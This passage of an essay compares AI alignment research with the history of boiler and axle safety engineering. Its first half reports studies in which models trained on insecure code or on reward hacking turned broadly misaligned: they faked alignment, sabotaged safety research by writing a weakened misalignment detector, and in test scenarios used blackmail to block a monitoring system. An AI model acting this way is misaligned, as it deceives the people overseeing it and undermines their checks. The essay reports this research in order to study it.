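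Kokotajlo thinks an attempt can be more or less of a "first" one, and he expects several critical attempts because each generation of AI systems may help build the next. He estimates the odds by judgement rather than measurement. If ordinary optimism were the only other difficulty, he would give people about a two-thirds chance of getting through one such attempt. The chance of getting through two independent attempts would then be 4/9, or about 44 percent. He thinks secrecy, poor understanding and above all the race between companies make the real odds much worse, and he puts the chance of failure under current plans at 80 or 90 percent.

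He also describes how developers could improve the odds. Tests so realistic that the AI system could not recognise them as tests would make the critical attempt less unlike earlier ones. Monitoring and layers of backup could make a failure survivable. Another participant places much hope in interpretability, research into what happens inside a model, because it might reveal a dangerous system in time to turn a critical failure into an ordinary one. A sceptic replies that a company might find the problem and carry on anyway, for fear that OpenAI would catch up.

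## The view that mechanisms should be found before the accident

If some AI failures would allow no second attempt, developers have to learn about them without waiting for an accident. They could try to cause similar failures deliberately in a laboratory, much as the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia did with boilers and nuclear engineers later did with small reactors. Supporters of this approach accept that engineers learn from accidents, but think that they learn slowly and only after serious harm.

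### Steam engines and software

The computer scientist Nancy Leveson made this case for ordinary software in *High-Pressure Steam Engines and Computer Software* (1992), which IEEE PSES's *Product Safety Engineering Newsletter* reprinted in 2021. James Watt's engines ran on steam at 5 to 15 pounds per square inch, and he opposed higher pressures because he expected explosions. After his patent expired in 1800, other engineers built high-pressure engines, and boilers exploded. Engineers quickly learned how steam acted in the cylinder, but they knew little about how pressure built up in the boiler or how corrosion weakened it.

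Designers fitted boilers with safety devices, including a valve that let out steam when the pressure became dangerous and a lead plug that melted if the boiler overheated, but the number of explosions kept rising. Leveson's main explanation is that nobody understood what went on inside a boiler until well after the middle of the nineteenth century. She adds that owners could get more work from an engine by overriding its safety devices, which the designers had not expected. Laboratory tests could have helped engineers understand boilers, but they probably would not have shown that owners would override the devices.

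Leveson calls trial and error a time-tested method, but "a very slow way to accumulate knowledge". Engineers analyse a failure, correct the design, and eventually write the correction into a code. Because this is slow, they soon look for theories that let them predict whether something will fall down without building it. She thought software engineers were inventing too many new tools and doing too few experiments on whether they worked.

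One of her examples is a safety method borrowed from hardware. Separate teams write several versions of a program, the computer runs them all, and the majority answer wins. Suppose there are three versions, and each gives a wrong answer with probability p. If their errors are independent, the probability that at least two are wrong is

3p² − 2p³.

With p at one in a thousand, this is about three in a million. But hardware engineers invented voting to deal with parts that fail at random, whereas programs fail because of design mistakes, and separate teams can make the same mistake. This would be a common-cause failure, in which supposedly separate parts fail together for one reason. Most computerised airliners of the time used the method, although several experiments had already cast doubt on the assumption that the programs fail independently.

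Leveson recommended keeping critical software simple until the science behind it was better developed. Ontario Hydro's computerised shutdown system for a nuclear plant had about 6,000 lines of code, few enough for engineers to check with formal methods. The system proposed for Britain's Sizewell B reactor had 100,000 lines, which she considered too many. AI developers can't easily follow this advice, because nobody writes a model's behaviour line by line.

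### Tests that yield measurements

Steven Byrnes worked as a physicist at an engineering firm from 2015 to 2021. Some of his colleagues built guidance systems for nuclear missiles, and others built instruments for the Parker Solar Probe, which had to work inside the Sun's outer atmosphere. In *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, he writes that they knew exactly what a device had to do and what heat, vibration and radiation it had to withstand. They also had a model that let them calculate the performance of the whole device from the tolerances of its parts.

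They then shook, heated, spun and irradiated the device and compared the measurements with the calculations. If a bracket that should bend by one millimetre in a vibration test bends by three without breaking, a pass-or-fail test would count this as a success. An engineer who compares the figures learns that the calculations left something out, and can look for it before launch. The Parker instrument worked the first time it entered the Sun's atmosphere, although nobody could have tested it there. Mars Observer failed despite similar care, so the method improves the odds but does not guarantee success.

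Byrnes doesn't think anyone can yet treat AI this way. It is hard to specify what an inventive system should do, and nobody can calculate from a model's weights how it will behave in a new situation. He compares AI models to a car that works 99.99 percent of the time on a warm, dry indoor track. That record is little help in predicting how the car will handle cold rain at high speed, unless somebody understands the car well enough to work it out. He accepts that developers can make language models very reliable at a particular task in a particular setting, but points out that users can still trick every one of them into breaking its rules.

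One possible answer is to specify only what an AI system must not do, such as break the law. Byrnes replies that a clever system would find loopholes in any list of prohibitions, and that if it obeyed the spirit of the list, a single rule against doing bad things would work as well as 300 pages. The second point is a little overstated, because the details could help a well-meaning system understand what people want, though they would not make a system well-meaning.

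A reader suggests using redundancy. If 99.9 percent of the AI copies in a data centre were aligned, engineers could handle the rest the way people build reliable institutions out of unreliable members. Leveson's voting programs give reason to doubt this, since copies of one model share all their weights and may well share their faults.

Byrnes still concludes that developers must find a way to do this kind of engineering. He guesses that the specification would describe an AI system's motivation rather than its individual actions. He says he doesn't know what the tests would look like, and he thinks developers are nowhere close.

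### Training a model to fail

Researchers could start by training an AI model to fail in a chosen way and then studying it. They call such a model a "model organism". Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* explains that the name refers to fruit flies and other species that biologists find easy to study. *Model Organisms of Misalignment*, a 2023 proposal from the AI company Anthropic, argued that researchers had almost no experimental evidence about the failures that worried them most, such as a model that behaves well in training in order to pursue another goal later. A skilfully deceptive model is hard to catch, so the proposal recommends starting with models that researchers have deliberately made deceptive.

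Another part of the proposal is to draw a "phase diagram", a chart of how the likelihood of a failure changes with training conditions, such as how often training rewarded the wrong behaviour. The chart would let researchers predict a failure as well as reproduce it.

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues produced a failure that few people would have predicted. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o by training it further on 6,000 requests for help with computer code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw and did not mention it. The resulting model also misbehaved in conversations unrelated to code. It praised Nazis, gave dangerous medical advice and lied about facts, and its accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, fell to 47.4 percent.

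*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes the two comparison groups in that experiment. One group of models was trained on secure code. The other was trained on the same flawed code, but the requests gave a legitimate purpose for it, such as teaching. Neither group seemed to become broadly misaligned, so the flawed code alone did not appear to be the cause. Betley and colleagues suspected that the model had learned something from the bad intention that the undisclosed flaws implied.

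Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced the failure and looked for its mechanism in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). Training on wrong advice about health, law or car repair also caused it, while training on correct advice did not. They used a tool that separates a model's internal activity into features, each of which tends to be active for a particular kind of text. They picked the 1,000 features, out of 2.1 million, whose activity had risen most after the bad training, and turned each one up. Ten had especially strong effects. Turning up one that they named the "toxic persona" made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and turning it down in the misaligned models suppressed the misbehaviour.

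This is much closer to Rankine's crack than a count of how often a model cheats is, because the researchers could make the failure appear and disappear by changing something inside the model. The feature also sometimes gave a warning before ordinary tests found anything wrong. About 200 good examples were apparently enough to repair a model trained on insecure code.

The repair may be less complete than it looked. Dubiński and colleagues retrained misaligned models on up to 10,000 good examples. GPT-4o then gave almost no bad answers to ordinary questions, but 0.41 percent of its answers were bad when it was asked to format them like code. The effect was much larger when they mixed good and bad examples from the start. When one-fifth of the examples were insecure code, GPT-4o gave bad answers to fewer than 0.4 percent of ordinary questions, but to 22.3 percent when asked for the code format.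 In another experiment, one-fifth of the training examples were poisonous fish recipes and the rest were harmless recipes without fish. The model behaved well when a user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7 percent of its answers were bad when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

The same team found a flaw in the original comparison. GPT-4.1, a newer model, was trained on insecure code for teaching. It looked safe when asked ordinary questions but gave bad answers 7.1 percent of the time when the question mentioned a class. All these models would have passed a test that used only ordinary questions.

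Researchers can now produce this failure at will, and have begun to predict parts of it. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, used a model's internal activity on a question before the narrow training to predict how well aligned its answers would be afterwards. But researchers still don't agree on an explanation. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, list three candidates: a bad character already latent in the model, the intention implied by the examples, and something about the training process itself. It is hard to decide between them because their supporters have used different models, data and training methods. Domingues and colleagues therefore gave eight models the same tests after training on thirteen datasets. They found that models with similar overall rates of misbehaviour could misbehave in very different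 ways, which makes the overall rate alone a poor way to test a theory.

### From cheating to sabotage

In November 2025 Anthropic reported a similar failure that started from reward hacking. Its researchers used reinforcement learning to train models on coding tasks with checkers that could be fooled, and gave the models information on how to fool them. Jose and Stastny (2026) report in *Shallow Beliefs* that the models that learned to cheat also began to reason about harmful goals, pretend to be aligned and sabotage safety research. When the researchers asked one model to help write code for the study, it produced a weakened tool for detecting misalignment, according to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*. Standard safety training made the model behave well in chat but not in programming.

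Anthropic found that when training instructions said reward hacking was acceptable, the model still cheated, but its wider misbehaviour almost disappeared. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* reports that Anthropic already uses this method, called inoculation prompting, to train its Claude models.

Jose and Stastny repeated the experiment with Llama-3.3-70B, a model from Meta. They gave 103 coding problems incorrect tests, so a correct program would fail and a model could pass only by cheating, for instance by ending the program before the tests ran. They scored misalignment from 0 to 1, using an automated audit and two invented situations. In one, the model could use blackmail to stop a company from installing a system that would monitor it. In the other, it could frame a colleague for breaking financial rules. Models that learned to cheat scored between 0.25 and 0.36 across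 the training runs, and inoculation prompting kept scores close to those of models that never learned to cheat.

The researchers also tried to protect a model before reinforcement learning by training it on about 56,000 invented documents that described reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find faults. The model came to speak well of reward hacking, even under hostile questioning, so the protection seemed to have worked. But after the model learned to cheat, it scored between 0.37 and 0.55, worse than the models with no protection. Like the lead plugs in boilers, this safeguard looked sensible but was designed without a full understanding of the mechanism, although it failed in an experiment and hurt nobody.

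Inoculation prompting may not be dependable either. Jose and Stastny mention another replication, by Golechha and colleagues, that found no measurable benefit. Dubiński and colleagues found that the inoculating instruction, or even a harmless one that resembled it, could bring the misbehaviour back. Teaching a model good rules beforehand is not enough. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained models to follow written rules that forbade gaming an evaluation, but the models still learned to cheat when later training rewarded it.

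### Whether laboratory failures resemble real ones

The obvious objection is that a failure built on purpose may not have the same mechanism as one that arises by itself. Engineers have faced this problem too, as when Rankine's hammer blows did not reproduce fatigue. The 2023 proposal accepts that this is a real risk for AI. A commenter on *Model Organisms of Misalignment* was blunter, writing that experiments in which researchers help the model misbehave "aren't very informative".

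Some evidence supports the objection. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned models on flawed text written by people, instead of text generated for the purpose. Broad misalignment appeared only if the original model was already slightly misaligned or the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent. Reward hacking on real coding tasks made their models more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, but not broadly misaligned.

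Under the proposal, researchers would respond by producing the same failure in many different ways, giving the model less help each time. They might first instruct a model to deceive, then test whether it deceives after ordinary training, and finally whether it does so after training meant to prevent deception. An explanation that holds in all these cases is more likely to hold for a failure nobody planned. In its 2025 study, Anthropic partly followed this approach by using tasks from the training of its actual products, though it still told the model how to cheat. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) tested leading models as autonomous agents in high-stakes scenarios and found them sabotaging code and assisting fraud. Although the scenarios were artificial, the models were not specially built to fail.

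This reply seems good enough to justify the experiments, but not to justify trusting a remedy just because it worked in one of them. Building models that misbehave is also risky. The 2023 proposal argued that models of the time were too weak to do serious harm, but that argument is less convincing now.

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment stress-testing team, thinks the failures studied so far are the easy ones. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), he uses his colleague Chris Olah's scale of difficulty, which includes the steam engine and the Apollo programme. If developers only have to train away faults they can easily detect, the problem is no harder than building the steam engine, and he expects them to succeed. But today's misaligned models often write out their bad intentions where anyone can read them, and he expects later models to hide them better.

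He worries most about training AI systems to pursue goals over long periods, such as running a business, because this rewards them for gathering money and influence. Early in 2024 he put the chance that this would be catastrophic at 20 to 25 percent. He wants researchers to build small versions of the failure now, while such training is still uncommon, and to learn to predict whether a model will be aligned from how it is trained.

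## How steam boiler explosions led to pressure vessel codes

In June 1816 a boiler burst on the steamboat Washington during a trial run on the Ohio River. The scalding water injured nearly all the crew and killed several. Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion* describes this as the first deadly boiler explosion on an American steamboat. Almost a century later, the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) issued a code for building safe boilers. Experimenters had worked out much of the necessary science within twenty years of the explosion, but boiler makers and owners took far longer to act on it.

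The US Commissioner of Patents estimated that 233 steamboat explosions killed 2,562 people and injured 2,097 between 1816 and 1848, according to Leveson's article in the IEEE PSES newsletter. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) cites a higher estimate of 3,270 deaths, by the historian Louis Hunter. Most of the boats that exploded worked on western rivers such as the Ohio and the Mississippi. Owners there chose simple high-pressure engines because fuel was plentiful but money and skilled mechanics were scarce. Some of the engineers who ran the boilers had apprenticed for only three months.

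### Blowing up boilers in a quarry

Steamboat engineers knew that boilers often burst when the water ran low, but they didn't know why. One theory was that the water broke down into hydrogen and oxygen, and the hydrogen exploded. Another was that cold water pumped into a hot, nearly dry boiler turned instantly into steam at enormous pressure. Many western steamboat men also thought only a sudden rise in pressure could burst a boiler, so an engineer could watch the pressure climb slowly and believe he was safe.

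In February 1830 the steamboat Helen McGregor exploded at Memphis and killed about 60 people, and Congress asked the Treasury Secretary, Samuel Ingham, to investigate. The Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for applied science, soon formed its own committee on explosions. The committee had no money for experiments, so it planned to send out questionnaires and look for patterns in past accidents. When Ingham read about the committee in a newspaper, he offered to pay for experiments, and the institute asked for about $1,500. Historians consider this the first federal research grant. The institute got its answers from these experiments, which the questionnaires could hardly have replaced.

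Alexander Dallas Bache, a professor of natural philosophy, led the tests between 1831 and 1836. His team built a small glass boiler and an iron one a foot across and three feet long, and fitted both with thermometers and gauges. Injecting water into hot steam lowered the pressure, and adding more water lowered it further. The team also showed that water did not break down into hydrogen and oxygen inside a boiler. In an abandoned quarry outside Philadelphia, they gradually raised the pressure in test boilers until the boilers exploded, which showed that an explosion did not require a sudden rise in pressure.

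A second group, led by the chemist Walter Johnson, built a machine to measure the strength of iron, steel and copper at high temperatures. This work helps explain why low water was dangerous, because plates with no water behind them overheat in the fire and weaken until ordinary steam pressure can burst them.

The iron test boiler was far smaller than the boilers used on the rivers, which were typically about 32 feet long and 42 inches across. The findings about steam still applied to them, because cold water cools steam in a boiler of any size. By 1837 the institute could burst a boiler at will and had measured how heat weakened the metal. This put it well into stage two and some way towards stage three.

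### Why few engineers heard the results

The institute published its report in instalments in its journal and printed only 500 separate copies. Few people who worked on the rivers knew of it. In 1848 the Commissioner of Patents began another study of explosions. His report, published the next year in 10,000 copies, included long extracts from the institute's work. Langlois and colleagues regard 1849 as the year when a wide public could first learn why boilers burst, more than a decade after the institute had found out.

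Some engineers didn't want to learn about boiler explosions. In *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion*, Bernhardt (2008) tells how a boy came aboard the steamboat Knoxville in December 1850, selling a pamphlet on explosions. The boat's engineer sent him away, saying that he understood his business, and later that day the boat blew up at a New Orleans wharf. The story comes from a captain who admired the pamphlet's author, and he may have chosen it to make a point. But wrong theories did persist. *Boiler Explosions*, a collection of old trade literature, includes an 1872 magazine article that was still arguing against the idea that electricity made boilers explode.

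Meanwhile, mechanics were making boilers safer without much theory. Most steamboat explosions happened at or near a dock. The pumps that fed water to the boilers ran off the engine's main shaft, so they stopped whenever the boat did, while the fire kept boiling the water away. Around 1850 many owners installed a "doctor pump", which kept working when the boat was stopped. To see the need for it, mechanics only had to notice that explosions tended to happen when the water was low. Glass tubes that showed the water level came into use at about the same time, as did boiler ends of wrought iron instead of cast iron.

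### The acts of 1838 and 1852

The Franklin Institute had recommended inspections, minimum standards for safety devices and crews, and penalties for breaking the rules. Congress did little until April 1838, when the Moselle exploded near Cincinnati. Langlois and colleagues give the death toll as 151, and some estimates are higher. The House of Representatives then passed a bill that the Senate had approved in January.

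Under the 1838 act, local federal judges appointed inspectors, who had to examine each boiler twice a year. The act did not say what they should look for. An inspector's only pay was a five-dollar fee from the boat's owner for each inspection, so he had little reason to fail a boiler. Many inspections were careless, and some were fraudulent. The act also made an explosion evidence of negligence in court, but few victims sued, partly because many steamboat owners had too little money to pay damages.

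The 1852 act created a federally funded Steamboat Inspection Service. Its inspectors licensed engineers and pilots and could order changes to a boat at any time. Boats had to carry safety valves, including one in a locked case so that the crew could not hold it shut, and had to keep their boilers properly supplied with water. Manufacturers had to stamp iron plates according to their quality.

The act also required a hydrostatic test every year. An inspector filled the boiler completely with water and pumped in more until the pressure reached one and a half times the highest pressure allowed in service. That working limit could not exceed 110 pounds per square inch (psi), so the highest test pressure was 165 psi. Water hardly compresses, so if the shell gives way, the water leaks out and the pressure drops at once, whereas compressed steam expands violently. An inspector could therefore find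 a weak boiler without causing an explosion. But the test shows only that the boiler was strong enough on that day, not how much strength it has left or how fast it is weakening.

The Treasury Department had less success with the Evans Patent Safety Guard, which contained an alloy meant to melt and give warning when the boiler got too hot. The idea came partly from Bache's experiments. He had found that steam pressure could squeeze some of the metals out of an exposed alloy and change its melting point, so he proposed enclosing the alloy in a tube. By 1855 the department had put Evans's guard on hundreds of steamboats, but Bernhardt writes that it apparently didn't work well. Engineers called it "humbug" and thought it took away their control of their own machinery, and their resistance ended its use by the early 1860s.

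### Whether the laws made steamboats safer

In 1966 the historian John G. Burke described these events as the failure of an unregulated industry. He argued that Americans trusted steamboat owners to protect passengers out of self-interest until the deaths and pressure from scientists and engineers forced the government to intervene. Langlois and colleagues tested part of this account by asking whether steamboats were getting more dangerous.

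In 1825 there were 0.080 explosions on the western rivers per million person-miles travelled by passengers and crew. By 1851, the year before the second act, the rate had fallen to 0.0056, about a fourteenth of the 1825 figure. The early figures vary widely because a few accidents could change them a great deal, but the long decline is clear.

They then used a regression, a statistical method for separating several influences on one outcome, to relate the logarithm of the explosion rate to the year, the average age of the boats, how crowded the boats were, and whether the 1852 act was in force. The coefficient for the act was −1.049, which means that explosions after the act occurred at roughly 35 percent (e^(−1.049)) of the rate that the other factors would have predicted. The act's estimated effect on deaths was even larger.

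The 1838 act had no statistically significant effect in the regression. The raw rate fell by more than half from 1838 to 1839, but this drop was not statistically distinguishable from the general decline.

Langlois and colleagues also projected the pre-1852 trend forward. The projected rate for 1853 was 0.0095 explosions per million person-miles, but the actual rate was 0.0022. At that year's traffic, this meant about 5 explosions instead of 22. By 1860 the gap had narrowed, with an actual rate of 0.0022 against a projected 0.0037. The act may therefore have brought forward improvements that would have come later anyway, though a projection eight years ahead is not very reliable.

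This is good evidence that something changed around 1852, but weaker evidence of what changed. Doctor pumps, glass gauges and the reprinted Franklin Institute report all appeared within a few years of the act. When Langlois and colleagues moved the supposed date of the change, they found no significant effect for 1848 or 1850 and weaker effects for 1854 and 1856, so the act's date fits best. They particularly credit the hydrostatic test, which is plausible, but their regression measures only the combined effect of the act's provisions.

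They also suggest that federal research may have done more for safety than federal rules. Their regression doesn't test this, because it has no measure of what engineers knew. Much of the early decline also came before the Franklin Institute reported in 1836, so its research can't explain that part.

Burke and his critics disagree less than they seem to. Each journey became safer, but traffic grew so quickly that explosions became more common, and boilers were still killing many people in 1850. The figures imply about 4 explosions on the western rivers in 1825, 14 in 1838 and 16 in 1850.

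The decline before 1852 supports the view that an industry will learn from its failures without waiting for a complete theory. But the decline took 26 years, and other boats and engineers remained after each explosion, so the industry could learn from it. The 1852 act also did not rule out a catastrophe. In April 1865, three of the Sultana's four boilers exploded on the Mississippi, and more than 1,500 people died. According to ASME's *The True Harnessing of Steam*, nobody ever determined the cause.

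### Boilers on land

The steamboat acts did not cover factories, which were also installing boilers. In 1854 an explosion at the Fales & Gray works in Hartford, Connecticut, killed 19 workers instantly, according to Scholars Collaborative's *1854 Boiling Over*. Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere*, first published in 1881, reports that 170 boilers exploded in the United States in 1880, killing 259 people. Sawmills and other woodworking mills had 47 of the explosions, while boats and docks had 15. ASME counts more than 2,000 explosions in the decade after its founding in 1880. About 100,000 boilers were in service by 1890, so at least one in 500 must have exploded each year.

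Insurance companies took on much of the inspection work. After a disastrous explosion in England in 1854, boiler users in Manchester formed an association that inspected its members' boilers, and another English company began selling insurance alongside inspections in 1859. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company brought the business to the United States in 1866. Fitch explains in *Some Distinctive Features of Steam Boiler Underwriting* that inspection used about half of the premiums. Between 1906 and 1915 inspectors found nearly 1.7 million defects, a little over 10 percent of them dangerous. An insurer had to pay for the damage if a boiler exploded, whereas an inspector under the 1838 act had earned his five dollars whether or not it did.

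Britain also made boiler owners report explosions. The *Boiler Explosions Act, 1882*, in the Irish Statute Book, gave the owner or user 24 hours to notify the Board of Trade, a government department, or face a fine of up to £20. The report form covered which part had failed, the boiler's working pressure and who had last inspected or insured it. The board could send independent engineers who knew how boilers were made and used, and could then order a formal investigation. According to Hansard, the Earl of Derby, who presented the bill to the House of Lords, said that bad boilers caused nearly all explosions, which helped correct the common habit of blaming the man who tended the fire.

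By 1905 boiler explosions killed 14 people a year in Britain and 383 in the United States. Leveson credits Britain's lower toll to the strict standards it had enforced since the late nineteenth century. But these figures don't account for the number of boilers in each country, and the United States was building factories much faster. Fitch also blamed an American spirit of "hustle". Still, these differences would have to be enormous to explain a 27-fold gap.

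### The crack inside the Grover boiler

On the morning of 20 March 1905, a boiler exploded at the R. B. Grover shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts. Part of the four-storey building collapsed and caught fire with about 200 people inside, and 58 of them died. The largest piece of the boiler flew 211 feet. *The Grover Disaster* (City of Brockton, 2018) calls the boiler over-worked, but the inquest found a different cause.

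*The Brockton Boiler Explosion* (1905) appeared in The Locomotive, the magazine of the Hartford company, which had insured and inspected the boiler and so had an interest in showing that its inspector was not to blame. The article reports that the boiler passed a hydrostatic test at 150 psi when it was new, in 1891. An inspector examined it inside and out in December 1904 and found nothing wrong, and the factory apparently did not use it again until the day before the explosion. Investigators afterward found its safety plug unmelted, which meant that the water had not run low.

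The boiler had split along a lap joint, in which the edge of one plate overlaps the next and rivets hold them together. Because the plates overlap, the shell is not quite round. Steam pressure pushes it towards a true circle, which bends the metal beside the joint each time the pressure rises and falls. A crack can start where the two plates touch and grow outwards through one of them. Nobody can see the crack, and no steam leaks out, unless it breaks through the plate or reaches a rivet hole.

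Two state inspectors and three from insurance companies told the inquest that lap joints were prone to such cracks and that no known test could find them. The inspectors may have wanted to protect their profession, but the boiler's clean record supports their testimony. The district attorney decided that nobody was criminally responsible, but said that whoever had invented the lap-joint boiler was morally to blame.

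Inspectors had known about these cracks for years, so the explosion taught engineers little about the mechanism, but it persuaded people to act. Massachusetts soon adopted rules written by a five-member Board of Boiler Rules, and in 1911 ASME appointed a committee to write a code that every state could use. Some manufacturers objected to limits on pressure. John C. Parker, a Philadelphia engineer and boiler maker, accused ASME of trying to sabotage his company. The committee submitted its final report, the 1914 edition of the ASME Boiler Code, in February 1915.

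### Turning the mechanism into a rule

The code let an engineer calculate the highest safe pressure for a boiler before anyone lit a fire under it. The calculation starts with hoop stress, the pull around the circumference of the shell. Imagine cutting a cylinder of length L in half lengthwise. If the steam has pressure P and the cylinder has radius R, the steam pushes the halves apart with a force of P × 2R × L. The metal along the two cuts has to hold them together. If its thickness is t, its area is 2 × t × L. Dividing the force by the area gives the stress:

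σ = PR / t.

So a boiler twice as wide needs plates twice as thick to carry the same pressure. The pull along the length of the boiler is half as great, PR / 2t. This explains why the Grover boiler split along its side, and why the code generally allowed the joints running around a boiler to be half as strong as those running along it.

A riveted joint is weaker than solid plate because the rivet holes remove metal. The code calls the ratio of the joint's strength to the plate's strength its efficiency, E. New York Department of Labor's *New York Codes, Rules and Regulations* works through an example of a lap joint with two rows of rivets. The holes are 0.75 inches wide and their centres are 2.875 inches apart, so the fraction of metal left between them is

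E = (2.875 − 0.75) / 2.875 = 0.739.

The engineer must also calculate the load at which the rivets would shear and the load at which they would crush the plate, and then use the lowest figure. In this example, the plate tears first.

Finally, the code divides the result by a safety factor, FS, which was 5 for new boilers. If TS is the tensile strength of the steel, the highest pressure allowed is

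P = (TS × t × E) / (R × FS).

The Grover boiler had a radius of 36 inches and plates three-eighths of an inch thick. If its steel had a strength of 55,000 psi and its joint an efficiency of 0.739, as in the New York example, the formula gives

P = (55,000 × 0.375 × 0.739) / (36 × 5) ≈ 85 psi.

Without the safety factor, the same calculation predicts that the boiler would burst at about 423 psi. For a sound shell, the rule therefore rests on a prediction, which makes it stage four knowledge.

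But the formula has no term for a hidden crack. With a safety factor of 5, a crack would have to destroy about four-fifths of the joint's strength before the boiler burst at its permitted pressure. A hydrostatic test at one and a half times that pressure would reveal the crack only once the joint had lost about 70 percent of its strength. A boiler with a deep crack could therefore pass one test and burst before the next.

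The committee responded by banning lengthwise lap joints on larger boilers. California Industrial Accident Commission's *Tentative Boiler Safety Orders* (1916) reprints the rule, which required butt joints along the length of any shell more than 36 inches across. In a butt joint, the plates meet edge to edge, and rivets fasten them to a metal strap on each side. This keeps the shell closer to a true circle and reduces bending. New York's examples of butt joints have efficiencies between 0.82 and 0.937, so the change also allowed higher pressures. Smaller boilers could still have lap joints, but only up to 100 psi. The Grover boiler was 72 inches across, so the new code would have prohibited its lap joint.

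The ban did not require engineers to agree on every detail of the mechanism. On the web forum that hosts a copy of The Locomotive's article, one steam enthusiast argues that the real fault was punching rivet holes instead of drilling them, because punching hardens the surrounding metal and makes it crack. He says British firms went on building large lap-joint boilers safely. If he is right, the committee banned more than it needed to, although inspectors still could not have seen between the plates of a joint with drilled holes.

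The committee expected to make mistakes, so it asked ASME to appoint a permanent committee that would revise the rules and hear from anyone affected at least once every two years. It also admitted that it had avoided departing too far from existing practice, to spare manufacturers and users undue hardship. Montana Code Annotated's *Safe working pressure* (2013) still distinguished between the two joints, requiring a safety factor of 4.5 for boilers with lap seams and 4 for those with butt straps.

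Thousands of older boilers already had lap joints, and scrapping them would have been expensive. California proposed to let owners keep using them at up to 165 psi if they passed inspection. If nobody could establish a boiler's age, the safety factor had to be at least 5.5. Inspectors understood that an old joint was more likely to be cracked, but they could not calculate how fast a crack was growing.

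## How broken railway axles led to a law of crack growth

Engineers studied railway axles, which bend back and forth with every turn of the wheels, and eventually learned to calculate how fast a crack grows. The work began with a mining official who broke chains on purpose, and it produced a formula more than 120 years later, in 1961.

### Chains, mail coaches and axles

In the 1830s the conveyor chains in the mines at Clausthal, in Germany's Harz mountains, kept breaking. The only substitute was hemp rope, which the mines had to import at great cost. Wilhelm Albert, a mining official, built a machine that loaded chains repeatedly, and in 1837 he published the first known fatigue test results, according to *A History of Fatigue* (Schütz, 1996). Albert also invented wire rope, which gave the mines an alternative to chains. But even strong wire ropes eventually failed by fatigue under repeated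 strain, as Braithwaite told London engineers in 1854 in *On the Fatigue and consequent Fracture of Metals*.

By 1853, some French mail-coach operators replaced every axle after 60,000 kilometres. Others inspected theirs after 70,000 kilometres and welded up any cracks, which mostly appeared where the axle changed thickness. These rules came from experience with coaches, so railways could not use them to predict how long a locomotive's axle would last.

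In May 1842, a train carrying people home from the king's birthday celebrations at Versailles crashed at Meudon. According to the engineering firm VEXTEC, the locomotive's axle broke, and the carriages ran into the engine and caught fire. The disaster made axle failure an urgent problem, but Rankine's evidence came from other broken axles. By 1854, a member of the Institution of Mechanical Engineers had seen a collection of hundreds, perhaps thousands. Engineers could compare so many because the rest of the railway kept running after each break.

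### A crack or a change in the iron

Rankine was right that a crack grew inwards from the sharp shoulder of the axle, but his reasons were less sound. He thought the iron's fibres could stretch in the journal but not inside the thicker body, so a shock stopped suddenly where the two met. He also thought vibrations changed abruptly there and tore the iron's molecules apart. When Rankine presented his paper, a Mr York replied with experiments on vibration and argued for hollow axles because they sounded much the same when struck before and after the wheels were fixed on tightly.

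Braithwaite's paper introduced many engineers to the word "fatigue", though he credited a colleague, Joshua Field, with suggesting it. In one of his cases, a brewery's cast-iron pump cranks ran for years before one broke, and people blamed neglect. Braithwaite noticed that workmen had lowered the pumps by 20 feet shortly before the break, which added 10 pounds per square inch to the load on the pistons. Another crank broke after the brewery later raised its reservoir, and a third broke after it lowered the pumps again. Stronger cranks then ran day and night for more than twelve years.

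Yet Braithwaite also wrote that in every such case the metal at the break had changed its structure, which was close to the crystal theory that Rankine rejected. Rankine told the same meeting that the paper strongly confirmed his own views, although his axles had stayed fibrous. The two men could agree because their remedies, a stronger crank or a smoother shoulder, helped under either theory. That is probably one reason the wrong theory lasted so long.

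The theory also fitted how the breaks looked. Metal that breaks under a single heavy pull usually stretches first, but a fatigue break shows no visible stretching, so the iron seemed to have become brittle. Sixty years of further breakages had not settled the question that accidents had raised. In 1903 James Ewing and J. C. W. Humfrey bent metal repeatedly and examined it under a microscope. Iron consists of crystals from the start, and they saw fine bands where layers within those crystals had slid over one another. Small cracks began in these bands. According to James (2014), these observations completely discredited the crystal theory.

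### How many turns before an axle breaks

August Wöhler, a senior engineer on a Prussian railway, wanted to know what loads an axle met in service and how many of them it could bear. He fitted railway cars with a gauge that recorded the axle's bending as scratches on a zinc plate, and ran them for 22,000 kilometres on lines around Berlin and Breslau. The greatest bending force he recorded was about 1.33 times the force from the car's weight alone.

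Wöhler then estimated that an axle would run about 200,000 miles before its bearings wore out, and that it would meet its greatest load less than once a mile. It would therefore be safe if it could survive 200,000 bends under that load. He had no data on whether it could, so he built machines that turned axles under a bending load until they broke.

Wöhler concluded in his final report of 1870 that fatigue depended mostly on how far the stress swung up and down, and less on its highest value. Below a certain stress, now called the fatigue limit, the metal seemed to survive any number of cycles. He dismissed earlier explanations as "Crystallization due to vibrations, by earth magnetism and other dark notions".

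His results appear in textbooks as an S–N curve, a graph of the stress S against the number of cycles N that a piece survives. Wöhler himself published tables, and his successor drew the curves. In 1910 the American engineer O. H. Basquin found a formula for the sloping part of the curve, which we can write as

Sᵏ × N = constant.

Here S is the stress amplitude, which is half the difference between the highest and lowest stress in a cycle, and experimenters find k by testing the material. If k is 5, halving S makes a part last 2⁵, or 32, times as long. Basquin took most of his numbers from Wöhler's tests, which were about 50 years old by then.

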